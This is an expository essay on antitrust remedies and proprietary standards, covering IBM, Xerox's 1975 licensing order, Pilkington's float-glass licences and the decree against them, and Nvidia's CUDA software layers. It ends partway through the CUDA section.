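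The two courts mainly disagreed about whether a dominant firm may aim a profitable price at a particular competitor. The appeals court allowed it, which protects customers from a rule that would keep prices high for the sake of less efficient firms. IBM estimated that Telex's manufacturing costs were 10 to 15 per cent above its own. But this argument is a weaker defence of the rise in processor prices. If customers paid IBM about the same in total, they gained little from the cheaper drives, and they stood to lose if the competitors closed. The competitors did not close, however, and Telex shipped more disk drives than it had forecast before the price cuts. The evidence for Christensen's view of what IBM wanted is therefore stronger than the evidence for his view that IBM had the power to achieve it.

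Memorex sued IBM soon after Telex won at trial. It claimed $750 million in damages before tripling, plus more for its subsidiaries, according to a document held by the Computer History Museum (2016). It eventually lost. Control Data did better by settling in 1973. IBM handed over its data-processing bureau business to Control Data and promised to stay out of that market for six years.

### What Telex took from IBM

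Telex could lawfully have reverse engineered IBM's drives once they were on sale, but it wanted to release its copies sooner, so it hired IBM engineers who knew about unreleased products. It promised one of them, John Clemens, a $500,000 bonus if he delivered a copy of IBM's new disk drive by November 1972. Judge Christensen found that the 18-month timetable would have been impossible without IBM's secrets, since IBM had needed five years. The stolen information also saved Telex 10 or 11 months on a tape drive. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit ordered Telex to pay IBM $18.5 million, and the two companies settled later in 1975.

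### Compatible processors and the government's case

Some IBM staff had worried that moving memory inside the processor would encourage competitors to study the processor itself. Gene Amdahl already knew IBM's processors because he had been one of the chief designers of System/360. He left IBM in 1970 to start his own company, which in 1975 delivered a large processor that ran the same programs as IBM's. A customer could therefore replace the central part of an IBM system and keep the software. IBM's higher processor prices had made this market more attractive to enter. *Historical Narrative The 1970s* (1980), testimony that economists prepared for IBM's defence in a government lawsuit, lists at least five other companies that followed Amdahl into compatible processors.

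The Justice Department had filed that lawsuit in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. One complaint was that IBM charged a single price for its machines, software and support, which left independent software firms little to sell. IBM announced separate prices for some of these services in June 1969. The computer makers Sperry Univac and Honeywell kept single prices because they thought customers would prefer them. A single price could therefore attract customers as well as exclude competitors.

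Figures for IBM's market share varied widely. A survey cited in Christensen's case put its share of all computing revenue at 64 per cent in 1952 and 35 per cent in 1970. The website ebbemunk.dk, which counts computer sales, puts it at 74 per cent in 1964 and 70 per cent in 1971. *Historical Narrative The 1970s* reports that IBM's American computing revenue stayed flat from 1968 to 1972, while its competitors' revenue almost doubled.

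The trial began in 1975 and was still under way in January 1982, when William Baxter dropped the case as "without merit". On the same day he announced the settlement that broke up the Bell System. Bell's local companies owned the only telephone line into most homes, whereas an IBM customer could by then buy nearly every part of a computer system from other companies.

The European Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Community, continued its own case against IBM. It accused the company of withholding interface information and of selling processors only with memory included. IBM settled in August 1984 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to publish the interface details of new System/370 hardware within four months of announcing a product, and to sell processors in the Community with no more memory than they needed for testing. Competitors would still start later than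 IBM, but they would no longer have to work out each new interface themselves.

### Hitachi, Fujitsu and the limits of copying

Compatible processors made advance information about IBM's designs even more valuable. In June 1982 American authorities charged employees of two Japanese companies, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, with trying to buy stolen IBM secrets. FBI agents had posed as consultants and sold them documents about a new IBM computer. Hitachi pleaded guilty in 1983 and was fined only $10,000, but it also agreed to pay IBM for using IBM's software.

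IBM's dispute with Fujitsu, another Japanese computer maker and a partner of Amdahl, concerned software that IBM had already released. An IBM-compatible computer needed an operating system that worked like IBM's, and IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its code. Arbitrators designed a way for Fujitsu to stay compatible without copying. A small group of Fujitsu staff could study IBM's programs in a secure building and write down the interface information that the rules allowed. Fujitsu's programmers, working elsewhere, would see only those notes. In 1988 the arbitrators set the price of a licence for Fujitsu's existing programs at about $833 million, including what Fujitsu had already paid. The outcome protected IBM's software income but gave Fujitsu a lawful way to remain compatible.

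### Copying the personal computer

IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. To get it to market quickly, IBM used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers could sell to other companies. IBM also published technical details so that outsiders could make programs and add-in cards. The main part that IBM owned was the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that started the computer and gave other programs a standard way to use the keyboard, screen and disks.

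IBM had published the BIOS code, so it was no longer a trade secret. Copyright still stopped competitors from copying the code, but copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. Makers of compatible machines relied on this distinction in clean-room reverse engineering. One team studied IBM's BIOS and described what each function did, such as which request moved the cursor and what the BIOS returned afterwards. A second team, whose members had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description. If some lines were similar, records of the process would help to show that nobody had copied them.

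Compaq announced an IBM-compatible computer in 1982 using its own BIOS. Phoenix Technologies began selling a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984, so even a small firm could enter the market without writing its own. IBM sued Corona and Eagle in 1984 for copying its code, and both agreed to stop.

### Why Micro Channel failed

In April 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new range of computers, the PS/2. Most models used Micro Channel, a new design for add-in card slots. It was faster and easier to set up than the old one, but cards for earlier computers did not fit. IBM held patents on Micro Channel and asked other manufacturers for royalties of up to 5 per cent of sales.

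The original personal computer had become a standard partly because anybody could make things for it, and by 1987 that worked against IBM. A customer who owned $600 worth of cards would have to replace them to move to Micro Channel. The old slots were fast enough for most office work, and other manufacturers could keep using them without paying for Micro Channel. In 1988 Compaq and eight other companies announced EISA, a faster slot that also accepted the old cards. Few manufacturers adopted Micro Channel, and many buyers stayed with the original slots.

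The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) concluded that IBM was not the dominant supplier of personal computers and that its customers could switch to other makers fairly easily. But Microsoft and Intel now controlled the most important interfaces, because they owned the operating system and the processor design that nearly every compatible computer used.

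### What the decrees did and what they left to others

The 1956 decree gave customers the right to own IBM's machines and attach any equipment they liked. Without it, IBM could have written a ban on Telex's drives into its leases. But no compatible drive appeared until ten years after the decree, when enough System/360 customers shared the same interface to repay the cost of designing a drive for it. The decree did not make IBM disclose the design of new products in advance. Engineers who left IBM supplied much of that information, sometimes unlawfully.

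The decree explains even less about the personal computer. Other firms could copy it because IBM bought the main parts from other companies and published the details, and the clean-room method let them do so lawfully. Most of the first buyers had no existing IBM programs that they needed to keep using, so they were free to choose a cheaper make.

After IBM asked a court in 1994 to end the decree, the Justice Department interviewed more than 100 IBM customers. It found that some owners of large IBM computers still could not move certain programs off System/390, a descendant of System/360, and it described IBM's market power there as "surviving but diminishing". In its reply to objections, the department noted that independent repair firms feared that without the decree IBM would delay their spare parts or insist on doing the repairs itself. The government agreed in 1996 to phase out the remaining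 terms, and proposed to end the last of those covering System/390 in July 2001, 37 years after IBM introduced System/360.

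## Xerox's copier patents and the 1975 licensing order

Throughout the 1960s, Xerox and its affiliates were the only companies in the world making copiers that used ordinary paper. When IBM entered the copier business in 1970, Xerox held more than 2,000 patents on copying and would not license them to anyone who wanted to make such a machine, whereas IBM by then licensed its computer patents freely. A 1975 order required Xerox to license its patents, and other copier makers then built on them. After the Bell System's 1956 decree, competitors in Bell's own industry had not done the same with Bell's patents.

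### Copying with static electricity

In 1938 Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, used static electricity to make a barely readable copy of a document. His process later became known as xerography, from the Greek for "dry writing". The federal judge Jon Newman describes how the finished version works in *SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1978). The machine charges a surface that holds electricity in the dark and loses it in the light. It then shines light on the original. The white parts of the page reflect enough light onto the surface to remove the charge, while the black letters leave it in place. A powdered ink called toner sticks to the areas still charged. The machine uses another charge to pull the toner onto paper, fixes it there with heat or pressure, and cleans the surface for the next copy.

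A simpler type of copier used paper coated with zinc oxide. The paper held the charge, so the machine didn't have to transfer the toner or clean anything. These machines cost less but needed more expensive paper. Suppose a coated-paper copier rents for $40 a month and each copy costs 4 cents, while a plain-paper copier rents for $100 and each copy costs 1 cent. The plain-paper machine is cheaper for any office that makes more than 2,000 copies a month.

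### How Xerox acquired the patents

Carlson tried 18 times between 1940 and 1944 to find a company that would back his invention, and IBM turned him down three times. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, finally took it on, and invented and patented many of the features an automatic copier would need. In 1947 it granted a licence to the Haloid Company, a small maker of photographic equipment in Rochester, New York, which later renamed itself Xerox.

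*SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation* (Meskill, 1981) traces how this licence turned into ownership. At first Xerox had only limited rights, and Battelle could license others. In 1948 Xerox obtained an exclusive licence, but it had to make "diligent efforts" to find other companies to develop the technology under sublicences. Yet it turned down requests from potential competitors, including IBM. In 1956 Battelle agreed to transfer the patents to Xerox in return for 55,000 Xerox shares and a reduced royalty that ended in 1965. The new agreement removed the duty to seek sublicensees. It also gave Xerox any xerographic patents that Battelle obtained in future, provided Xerox paid for at least $25,000 of research there each year.

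During the 1950s, Xerox spent more than its total earnings on developing its first automatic copier, the 914 (Mamrak 2023, *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*). In 1958 it considered letting IBM make and sell the machine, but IBM thought it was a bad business risk. Xerox delivered the first 914s in March 1960, and its revenue rose from $47 million that year to $1.7 billion in 1970. Few people would deny that Xerox had earned a reward for the risk it took, and the later dispute was about how long that reward should last and how much of the industry it should cover.

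### How the thicket outlived its first patents

Carlson received patents in 1940 and 1942, according to *Electrophotography*, an account of patenting in the copier industry. They lasted 17 years, so they expired in 1957 and 1959, before any customer had a Xerox 914. If a copier had needed only Carlson's original idea, anyone could have started making one in 1960.

A practical machine also needed ways to spread the charge evenly, feed the paper, apply the toner and clean the surface, and each could have its own patents. For example, a patent granted in 1955 on a cleaning method would expire in 1972, while one granted in 1968 on a faster way to apply toner would last until 1985. In 1973 a competitor could lawfully copy the old cleaning method, but without the faster toner method its machine might be too slow to sell. If it waited until 1985, Xerox would have patented further improvements.

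The FTC later accused Xerox of doing this deliberately. Its complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1975), alleged that Xerox had tried to build up patents "equivalent in scope to expired patents". The FTC also objected to the size and complexity of Xerox's patent collection and to the "obscurity of boundaries" between what the patents covered and what they left free.

The number of patents alone could make a patent thicket dangerous to a competitor. Suppose a competitor's copier has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding each of 2,000 patents. If these chances are independent, its chance of avoiding all of them is only about 14 per cent (0.999^2000). Infringing a single patent could force the competitor to stop selling its machine, even if it won most of the arguments in court.

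### Licences for the less valuable market

Xerox licensed its patents for coated-paper copiers. SCM, one of the leading makers of these machines, introduced one in 1962 that infringed some of Xerox's patents. After a brief lawsuit against SCM, Xerox granted it a licence in 1964 that covered only coated-paper copiers. SCM repeatedly asked for plain-paper rights, and Xerox refused each time. The FTC alleged that other licences allowed plain-paper machines only if they were slow, and that Xerox used its patents to gain access to its competitors' technology.

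Mamrak suggests that Xerox refused to license its patents because it expected to lose more from competition than it could earn in royalties. Xerox's managers also seem to have expected that they would eventually have to license. In 1969 its president said, "It's clear that we don't want to license until we have to".

Xerox's pricing may have added to the protection. From 1968 it offered discounts based on the total number of copies a customer made on all its Xerox machines. Coated-paper copiers could compete only for small jobs, so a customer who gave them those jobs could lose the discount on large jobs, where Xerox had no competition. Suppose an office makes 90,000 copies a month on large Xerox machines and 10,000 on small ones, at 3 cents each, and gets 5 per cent off everything if the total reaches 100,000. If it moves the small jobs to a competitor, it saves $285 but loses a $135 discount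 on the large ones. The competitor would have to charge less than $150 for work that Xerox lists at $300.

IBM introduced a plain-paper copier in 1970, and Litton Industries followed in 1972. Xerox sued both for patent infringement and, according to Newman, also sued every other company that entered the market in the early 1970s. In 1971 Xerox still took about 95 per cent of the roughly $1 billion that Americans spent on plain-paper copiers and their supplies. Its share of spending on all office copiers, excluding supplies, was 86 per cent.

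### The terms of the 1975 order

The FTC issued its complaint in January 1973, challenging Xerox's patents, its policy of leasing machines instead of selling them, its discounts, and its agreements with its foreign affiliates, Rank Xerox in Britain and Fuji Xerox in Japan. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a first settlement after receiving public comments, and approved a revised, possibly stricter, version in July 1975. Xerox did not admit breaking the law. Its chief executive, Peter McColough, later said he had settled so the company could concentrate on its business again.

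The consent order had these main terms:

- Each licensee could use any three patents free of charge. It could use the rest for royalties that Xerox had to cap at 1.5 per cent of the licensee's revenue from a product.
- The duty to license included foreign patents, among them those of Rank Xerox and Fuji Xerox, and new patents issued until 1981.
- Xerox had to drop its infringement suits and end one discount plan for customers who made very large numbers of copies.
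- In return, Xerox could obtain non-exclusive licences to its licensees' own xerographic patents.

The cap mattered because a copier might use many patents. A company that sold $20 million of copiers using 200 Xerox patents would owe at most $300,000 in royalties. Without a cap, a royalty of 0.25 per cent on each patent would add up to half its revenue from those copiers.

The order did not break up Xerox or ban most of the pricing practices in the complaint. The economist Timothy Bresnahan, whom Mamrak quotes, thought the FTC was right to concentrate on patents, because the pricing practices were "the fruits not the causes of monopoly power". A British inquiry reported in 1976 that Rank Xerox's restrictive patent licensing was against the public interest, but it recommended no remedy because the American order already required Rank Xerox to license its British patents (Hansard, 1978).

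### How far Xerox's share fell

According to Bresnahan's figures, prices for plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30 per cent between 1972 and 1977. Over the same period, Xerox's share of net new placements fell from nearly 100 per cent to less than 20 per cent. Net new placements are the copiers that offices added each year minus those they gave up, so the measure leaves out most of the copiers already in use.

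Xerox's share of all copiers in use must have fallen much more slowly. For example, suppose offices have 100,000 plain-paper copiers, 95,000 of them from Xerox, and add 20,000 more, 4,000 of them from Xerox. Xerox's share of the additions is 20 per cent, but it still has 99,000 of the 120,000 machines in use, or 82.5 per cent. Counting machines also gives a small desktop copier the same weight as a large one that earns far more rent. In 1978 Newman still called Xerox the world leader in plain-paper copiers. The figures therefore show that competitors won most of the new business within five years, but not that Xerox had become a minor producer.

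### Measuring the effect on invention

Mamrak tested whether the order led other companies to invent more. Patent offices sort inventions into broad technology classes and divide these into narrow ones. He counted the American patent applications that everyone except Xerox filed from 1970 to 1985 in 2,210 narrow classes within 141 broad ones. In 313 of the narrow classes, Xerox had at least one patent on the patent office's published list of patents available for licensing.

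He then compared narrow classes within the same broad class. If the order encouraged invention, applications should have risen most where Xerox had owned the largest share of the patents. This removes the effect of anything that changed a whole broad class in a particular year, such as a general boom in optics.

After 1975, other applicants filed about 0.19 more applications a year in a narrow patent class for each additional percentage point of its patents that Xerox had to license. A class in which Xerox had to license 10 per cent of the patents would gain about two applications a year, compared with an average of 15 in all the classes. Across all the affected classes, the gain came to about 160 applications a year, or 1.4 per cent. The margin of error on that total runs from almost no extra applications to slightly more than 300 a year. The 1.4 per cent figure is small partly because these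 classes also contain many inventions unrelated to copiers.

Several checks support the result. The most affected classes did not show a faster rise before 1975. The gain came from classes where Xerox had to license at least five patents, and there was no clear effect where it had to license only one. Mamrak also matched 1,311 of Xerox's patents with similar patents from other owners. Citations of the Xerox patents rose faster than citations of the matched patents from 1977 to 1979 and were about 50 per cent higher in 1978, but the gap soon closed.

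Japanese applicants accounted for about three-quarters of the estimated increase in applications. The estimates for American applicants and those from other countries were too small to rule out chance. Mamrak repeated the analysis with applications filed in Japan, in case Japanese companies had just started to patent their existing inventions in the United States because they could now sell copiers there. This analysis also found an increase among Japanese firms.

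The gain came almost entirely from established companies, whereas Bell's free patents had helped small and new inventors most. It was largest among Japanese firms that already held patents in the same fields as Xerox, including Canon, Ricoh, Minolta and Sharp. The licences seem to have been most useful to companies that already knew a lot about copying. These Japanese firms made smaller, cheaper machines for offices that needed fewer copies, and their patents increasingly used words associated with small copiers.

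The journal version of Mamrak's paper, *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation* (2026), reaches the same conclusions about the direction of the effect and the role of Japanese companies. Its abstract describes the affected classes more cautiously, as those more likely to contain copier inventions, whereas the 2023 paper called them fields in which Xerox's patents became available. The new wording fits the evidence better because the order also ended Xerox's lawsuits, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the licences from that of ending the lawsuits.

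*How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary by Charles River Associates, the consulting firm where Mamrak works, attributes the contrast with the Bell case to patents being the main obstacle for Xerox's competitors.

### Would the market have opened anyway?

IBM and Litton had entered the market before the order, so Xerox's lawsuits did not stop every competitor. Kodak entered in the 1970s, and both it and IBM pursued the customers who made the most copies, from whom Xerox earned most of its money. A large copier took years to develop, so any company that launched one soon after July 1975 must have begun work while Xerox was still refusing licences. The fall in prices and in Xerox's market share, which Bresnahan measured from 1972, may also have begun before the order.

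Some important patents were also close to expiry. Xerox took over Battelle's patent collection in January 1959. Any patent in it that had already been granted would expire by January 1976, six months after the order, so the licences saved competitors little waiting time for the oldest inventions.

These points weaken the claim that the order alone ended the monopoly, but the order was still important. Almost all of the 2,600 or so patents on the published list were still in force in 1975, and some would have lasted into the 1990s. IBM could afford to fight Xerox in court for years, but a company planning to sell cheap desktop copiers at a small profit might not have taken the risk. The order probably mattered most for these cheaper machines, as Mamrak's evidence also suggests.

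### Did the order mainly help foreign companies?

Opponents of antitrust cases against large American technology companies often warn that the cases will benefit foreign competitors. Mamrak quotes a Wall Street Journal article which argued that such cases would "shrink American dominance" of the industry. His results seem to support this worry, and he wrote in his 2023 paper that it might be justified. In a later version of the study, included in his thesis *Sources and Consequences of Market Power* (2024), he says only that the worry may be worth investigating.

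He gives two reasons for caution. The Japanese companies did well because they chose a part of the market that Xerox had neglected, and American companies could have licensed the same patents on the same terms. American offices also got cheaper copiers and more models, whoever made them. In an article for the website ProMarket, Mamrak adds that the public had gone without some inventions while Xerox's patents protected its monopoly.

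The order moved some profits from an American company to Japanese ones, but it did not badly damage American research in the field. Mamrak estimates that Xerox and its subsidiaries filed 16 to 30 fewer patent applications a year than they otherwise would have, a much smaller change than the 160 applications that other firms added. Some American companies also made money from Japanese copiers. By 1978 SCM was selling two models that a Japanese manufacturer made for it.

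### SCM v. Xerox

SCM had sued Xerox in July 1973, claiming that the refusal to license had cost it more than $500 million. After a 14-month trial, the jury found in 1978 that Xerox had held an illegal monopoly by 1969 and that SCM had lost $37.1 million as a result, which antitrust law would triple to $111.3 million. But the jury found that SCM could have avoided the whole loss by suing earlier. It rejected SCM's claim that Xerox had agreed with its affiliates to refuse licences, and found that Xerox had not obtained patents mainly to block competitors.

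Judge Newman refused to award damages, ruling that a company should not have to pay them merely because it decided, on its own, not to license valid patents. In 1981 the appeals court agreed that Xerox owed nothing. Meskill, writing for the court, held that a company that acquired a patent lawfully does not break antitrust law by doing what patent law allows, including refusing to license it.

The case therefore depended on whether Xerox had acquired Battelle's patents lawfully in 1956, and the court thought it had. Xerox didn't deliver a 914 until four years later, and the jury had found that even in 1964 there was no separate market for office copiers. The purchase also didn't remove a potential competitor, because Battelle was a research institute.

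SCM argued that the buyer of a patent should get only as much control as it needs to make its investment worthwhile. The court rejected this rule because it would give buyers weaker rights than inventors. The rule could also have hurt inventors such as Carlson, who had no money to develop his idea and needed a company to buy it.

The ruling left limits on both buying patents and refusing to license them. Meskill wrote that a company that already dominates a market would break the law by buying a patent covering a large part of that market if it knew the purchase would give it a monopoly. Companies also may not agree with each other to refuse licences. Xerox bought its most important patents before the market existed and decided on its own to withhold them, unlike RCA's partners, who had pooled theirs by agreement.

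Goetz and Schwartz (1981) argue in *Industry structure investigations* that judging the FTC's order requires deciding how to balance the aims of patent law against those of antitrust law. The appeals court struck that balance in Xerox's favour, but by then the company had been licensing its patents for six years under a settlement that no court had required.

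## Pilkington's glassmaking secrets after its patents expired

Xerox had to license its copier patents while most of them were still in force. The main American patents of Pilkington, a British glassmaker, had expired by the end of 1982, but for another 12 years the company controlled where its competitors could build factories. Its licences covered secret know-how as well as patents, and Pilkington argued that the secrets had not expired.

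### Floating glass on molten tin

Until the 1960s manufacturers made flat glass either as plate glass, which gave a clear view but needed grinding and polishing, or as sheet glass, which was cheaper but wavy. In the late 1950s Pilkington developed the first commercially successful version of a third method, the float process. Molten glass flows onto a bath of molten tin under a protective atmosphere and spreads into a flat layer. The glass cools as it moves along the bath until it is stiff enough to leave the tin as a continuous ribbon, which needs no grinding or polishing. By 1970 float glass had almost completely replaced plate glass, according to the Department of Justice's explanation of its case in *United States v. Pilkington plc and Pilkington Holdings Inc* (1994).

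The basic idea of the float process was old, as an American with no connection to Pilkington had received a patent on one version in 1902, the Department of Justice (1994) noted in its complaint against the company. Pilkington made the process work in a factory and obtained more than 1,000 patents in various countries on its improvements.

A patent need not contain everything a manufacturer learns by running a process, such as the best temperature for each part of the bath. That knowledge was valuable because mistakes were expensive. A float plant cost $100 million to $150 million, could not easily make anything else, and ran without a break for 8 to 12 years or more before a major rebuild. Manufacturing processes are also generally easier to hide than product designs (Scherer, 2015), and a competitor who bought a window could learn little from it about the bath that made it.

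### What the licences required

Unlike Xerox, Pilkington chose to license all its main competitors, beginning in 1962. By 1994 it had more than 60 agreements, and its licensees and its own factories made over 90 per cent of the world's flat glass. The agreements differed in detail, but most had these terms:

- The licensee could make float glass only in named countries, usually those where it already made flat glass.
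- It could use the know-how only to make and sell flat glass, and could not pass it on to another manufacturer.
- For an agreed period, it had to disclose its own improvements to Pilkington and license them back.
- It had to keep the know-how confidential until it became public knowledge.
- Arbitrators in London would settle any dispute under English law.

These terms gave licensees less reason to improve the process. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each plant that uses it. A licensee with four plants at home would lose $2 million by developing it. If it could also sell the improvement to ten foreign plants for $500,000 each, it would make $3 million. Pilkington also maintained that licensees broke the agreement if they used its know-how to develop a wider range of float technology.

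The licences quickly spread a better process around the world, but the Justice Department thought they also made Pilkington's strongest competitors less likely to develop rival processes. Pilkington turned down applicants that did not already make flat glass, so the companies that most needed a licence to enter the industry could not get one.

### How the limits outlived the patents

After the patents expired, the agreements still allowed licensees to use Pilkington's know-how only in the named countries. Pilkington held licensees to those limits until they could prove that all of the know-how had become public. For example, a licensee that showed that 190 of the 200 techniques in its plant had appeared in expired patents or other publications would still be unable to build abroad because of the other ten, even if other methods worked just as well.

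Robert Litan, a Justice Department official, told reporters that most of the technology Pilkington claimed as secret was already public and that the rest was not valuable enough to justify such broad limits (Federal News Service, *Weekly Media Availability with Attorney General Janet Reno*, 1994).

Independent discovery is one lawful way around a trade secret, but it was hard for Pilkington's licensees to prove. They had already received Pilkington's secrets, so Pilkington could argue that anything they invented later had come from those secrets. PPG, an American glassmaker, patented its own float method, the LB process, in the mid-1970s. When PPG took part in building a plant in Shenzhen, China, Pilkington began arbitration in 1985, arguing that its know-how had "tainted" the whole LB process. Trade-secret lawsuits between AI firms raise a similar question about what engineers may use from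 earlier work.

The arbitration lasted until 1992. The arbitrators rejected the taint argument and found that much of the claimed know-how had been public by 1985, but PPG had failed to prove this for 45 items. They did not decide whether any of the 45 was valuable enough to count as a trade secret. According to PPG, they also accepted that it could by then have developed the LB process without Pilkington's technology, but still awarded Pilkington a royalty. *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Pilkington Plc* (1993), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, repeats this account. Pilkington soon gave notice of another arbitration. PPG said it concerned whether the glass in PPG's Canadian and Italian plants had always filled 70 to 90 per cent of the width of the bath, as an earlier settlement allegedly required.

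Other American licensees had mixed results in disputes with Pilkington. Pilkington sued Guardian in 1983 over a plant in Luxembourg. After an unfavourable preliminary ruling, Pilkington let Guardian build outside its licensed territory if it kept the know-how confidential. Pilkington also sued AFG over royalties on plants that used AFG's own technology. In 1985, AFG accepted substantial limits on using and selling that technology.

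Companies without a licence had made no promises to Pilkington, but they still had trouble finding customers. International Technologies Consultants (ITC), an American firm that designed float plants, said it had developed its method from public information and accused Pilkington of warning customers, lenders and suppliers that anyone who used another firm's float technology risked a lawsuit. Even a weak threat could reduce what buyers would pay. If the buyer of a $120 million plant saw a 5 per cent chance that a court would close it and make it worthless, the expected loss would be $6 million, and an unlicensed designer might have to cut its price by that much. ITC's account is partisan because it was suing Pilkington at the time, but the Department of Justice agreed in its *Response of the United States to Public Comments* (1994) that Pilkington had made unjustified claims against new competitors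 and the firms they dealt with.

### The government's case and the cost to plant builders

The Justice Department sued Pilkington on 25 May 1994 and filed a proposed settlement the same day. It accused the company of monopolising the world market for designing and building float plants, not the market for glass itself. PPG had put Pilkington's share of world flat-glass sales at only about 20 per cent in its own lawsuit.

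Between 1984 and 1991, 55 new float glass plants opened, 46 of them outside North America. The US Department of Justice expected another 30 to 50 by 2000, and thought American firms could win 10 to 50 per cent of the contracts if Pilkington's limits disappeared. The department's explanation of the case estimated the resulting exports at $500 million to $2.5 billion, while its *Justice Department Files First Antitrust Suit Against Foreign Company* (1994) estimated $150 million to $1.25 billion over six years.

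The lower estimate is easier to defend. The department calculated that a $100 million foreign plant designed by an American firm would bring the United States $35 million to $50 million of work. At $50 million each, 3 plants (10 per cent of 30) would bring $150 million, and 25 plants (half of 50) would bring $1.25 billion. The higher estimate equals 10 to 50 per cent of the full $5 billion cost of 50 plants, so it seems to include money that would have gone to local builders and suppliers.

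No court tested the accusations, and Pilkington said they "would not have survived a test in court". The department later qualified some of them, acknowledging that American licensees' duty to hand over improvements had expired long before and that Pilkington had not expressly banned the licensees from exporting glass. Pilkington had sometimes blocked those exports with patents in the destination countries, but those patents had expired too. Litan also overlooked Guardian, which had won the right to build abroad, when he said American firms had been "locked out of this market entirely". But the limits on territory and on passing on the know-how were still in force, and the agreements themselves are strong evidence of them.

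### What the 1994 decree changed

The court entered the consent decree on 22 December 1994, for ten years. Pilkington did not admit breaking the law. The decree had these main terms:

- American licensees could use the know-how Pilkington had given them anywhere in the world, and license it to others, without paying. They still had to take reasonable steps to protect any genuine trade secrets.
- Before Pilkington could pursue a claim against an unlicensed American firm over know-how it had disclosed to American licensees, it had to identify each alleged secret. It also needed a good-faith argument that the firm had obtained the secret unlawfully, and had to explain its case to the Justice Department in writing.
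- Pilkington could not stop foreign licensees from making float glass in North America, though it could charge them for know-how it had never given to an American licensee.
- It could not threaten customers or lenders for using the technology it had disclosed to American licensees if they got it from an American firm.

The second term dealt with the vague threats that ITC had complained about. A customer could now find out which technique Pilkington claimed to own, and the designer could replace it or defend the right to use it.

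The decree did not require Pilkington to teach its methods to anyone. The 1958 order against RCA had required RCA to supply technical information, but Pilkington's American licensees already had the know-how and mainly needed permission to use it elsewhere. Unlicensed firms still had to develop a design or hire experienced people. Pilkington also kept its patent rights, and most foreign licensees remained under its restrictions outside North America, where American antitrust law had less reach.

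Pilkington's technology director, Robin Nicholson, told the Financial Times, "We have got what we wanted", because the company could still license a substantial amount of its know-how. The Justice Department replied that Pilkington had conceded during the settlement talks that it had very little important recent technology. Competitors without that technology were already making glass that sold well against Pilkington's. In a 1998 appeal in ITC's lawsuit, Judge Kleinfeld still described the industry as "dominated by Pilkington and its licensees". The decree may still have worked, since it was meant to let those licensees compete with Pilkington and one another, which they could do while together dominating the industry.

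### How long industrial secrets last

Pilkington had given its secrets to competitors under contract. A company that keeps its methods to itself has to worry more about leaks, which seem to happen quickly. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

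Rivals still need time and money to use what they learn. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the original developer and took about 70 per cent as long. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development, often because the developer had know-how that its patents did not disclose. Competitors copied about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

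Many companies prefer secrecy to patents. In a 1994 survey analysed by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), 1,478 research laboratories run by American manufacturers reported that secrecy had effectively protected about 51 per cent of their new products and patents about 35 per cent. For new processes, the figures were 51 per cent for secrecy and 23 per cent for patents. Getting to market first was slightly more effective than secrecy for products, but less effective for processes. Companies seemed to rely much more on secrecy to protect their products than they had in an earlier survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), and large companies seemed to rely somewhat more on patents.

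These surveys depend on what managers know and remember, and a manager who does not notice a leak may think that secrecy worked. The percentages also do not measure how much profit a secret earned or how long it lasted. Citations offer a check that does not depend on managers' opinions. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the typical lag before one firm cited another's work was 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for scientific papers. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a firm can learn of an idea years before it publishes work that builds on it.

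Mansfield's average of about a year is a poor guide to how long Pilkington could restrain its licensees. They had known its methods for decades, but its contracts restricted where they could use them.

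## Nvidia's CUDA software as a proprietary standard

Like Pilkington, Nvidia uses licence terms to control its technology. Its CUDA software is free, but the licence limits which chips developers can use it with. Most AI software has used CUDA to run on Nvidia's chips, so a competitor needs both a good chip and a way to run programs written for Nvidia's. This makes CUDA a proprietary standard, much like the connection between IBM's processors and its disk drives.

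### How a program becomes tied to one chip

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs first drew images for video games, but they also suit AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers called matrices. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, according to Maruccia's *Open source project is making strides in bringing CUDA to non-Nvidia GPUs*. CUDA let programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics.

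AI software passes through several layers on its way to the chip. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has an equivalent for each.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On AMD chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets researchers describe a model in a few lines | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Tuned libraries | Supply fast versions of common calculations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen |
| Language | Lets programmers write their own calculations | CUDA C++ | HIP |
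| Compiler | Turns that code into instructions for the chip | NVCC | hipcc |

A researcher who uses PyTorch to multiply two matrices writes the same line of code for an Nvidia chip as for an AMD one, because PyTorch passes the job to Nvidia's cuBLAS library or AMD's rocBLAS. If the libraries lack a calculation or do it too slowly, the programmer may write a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU itself. A kernel written in CUDA C++ ties the program to Nvidia, because it will not run on an AMD chip until somebody converts it.

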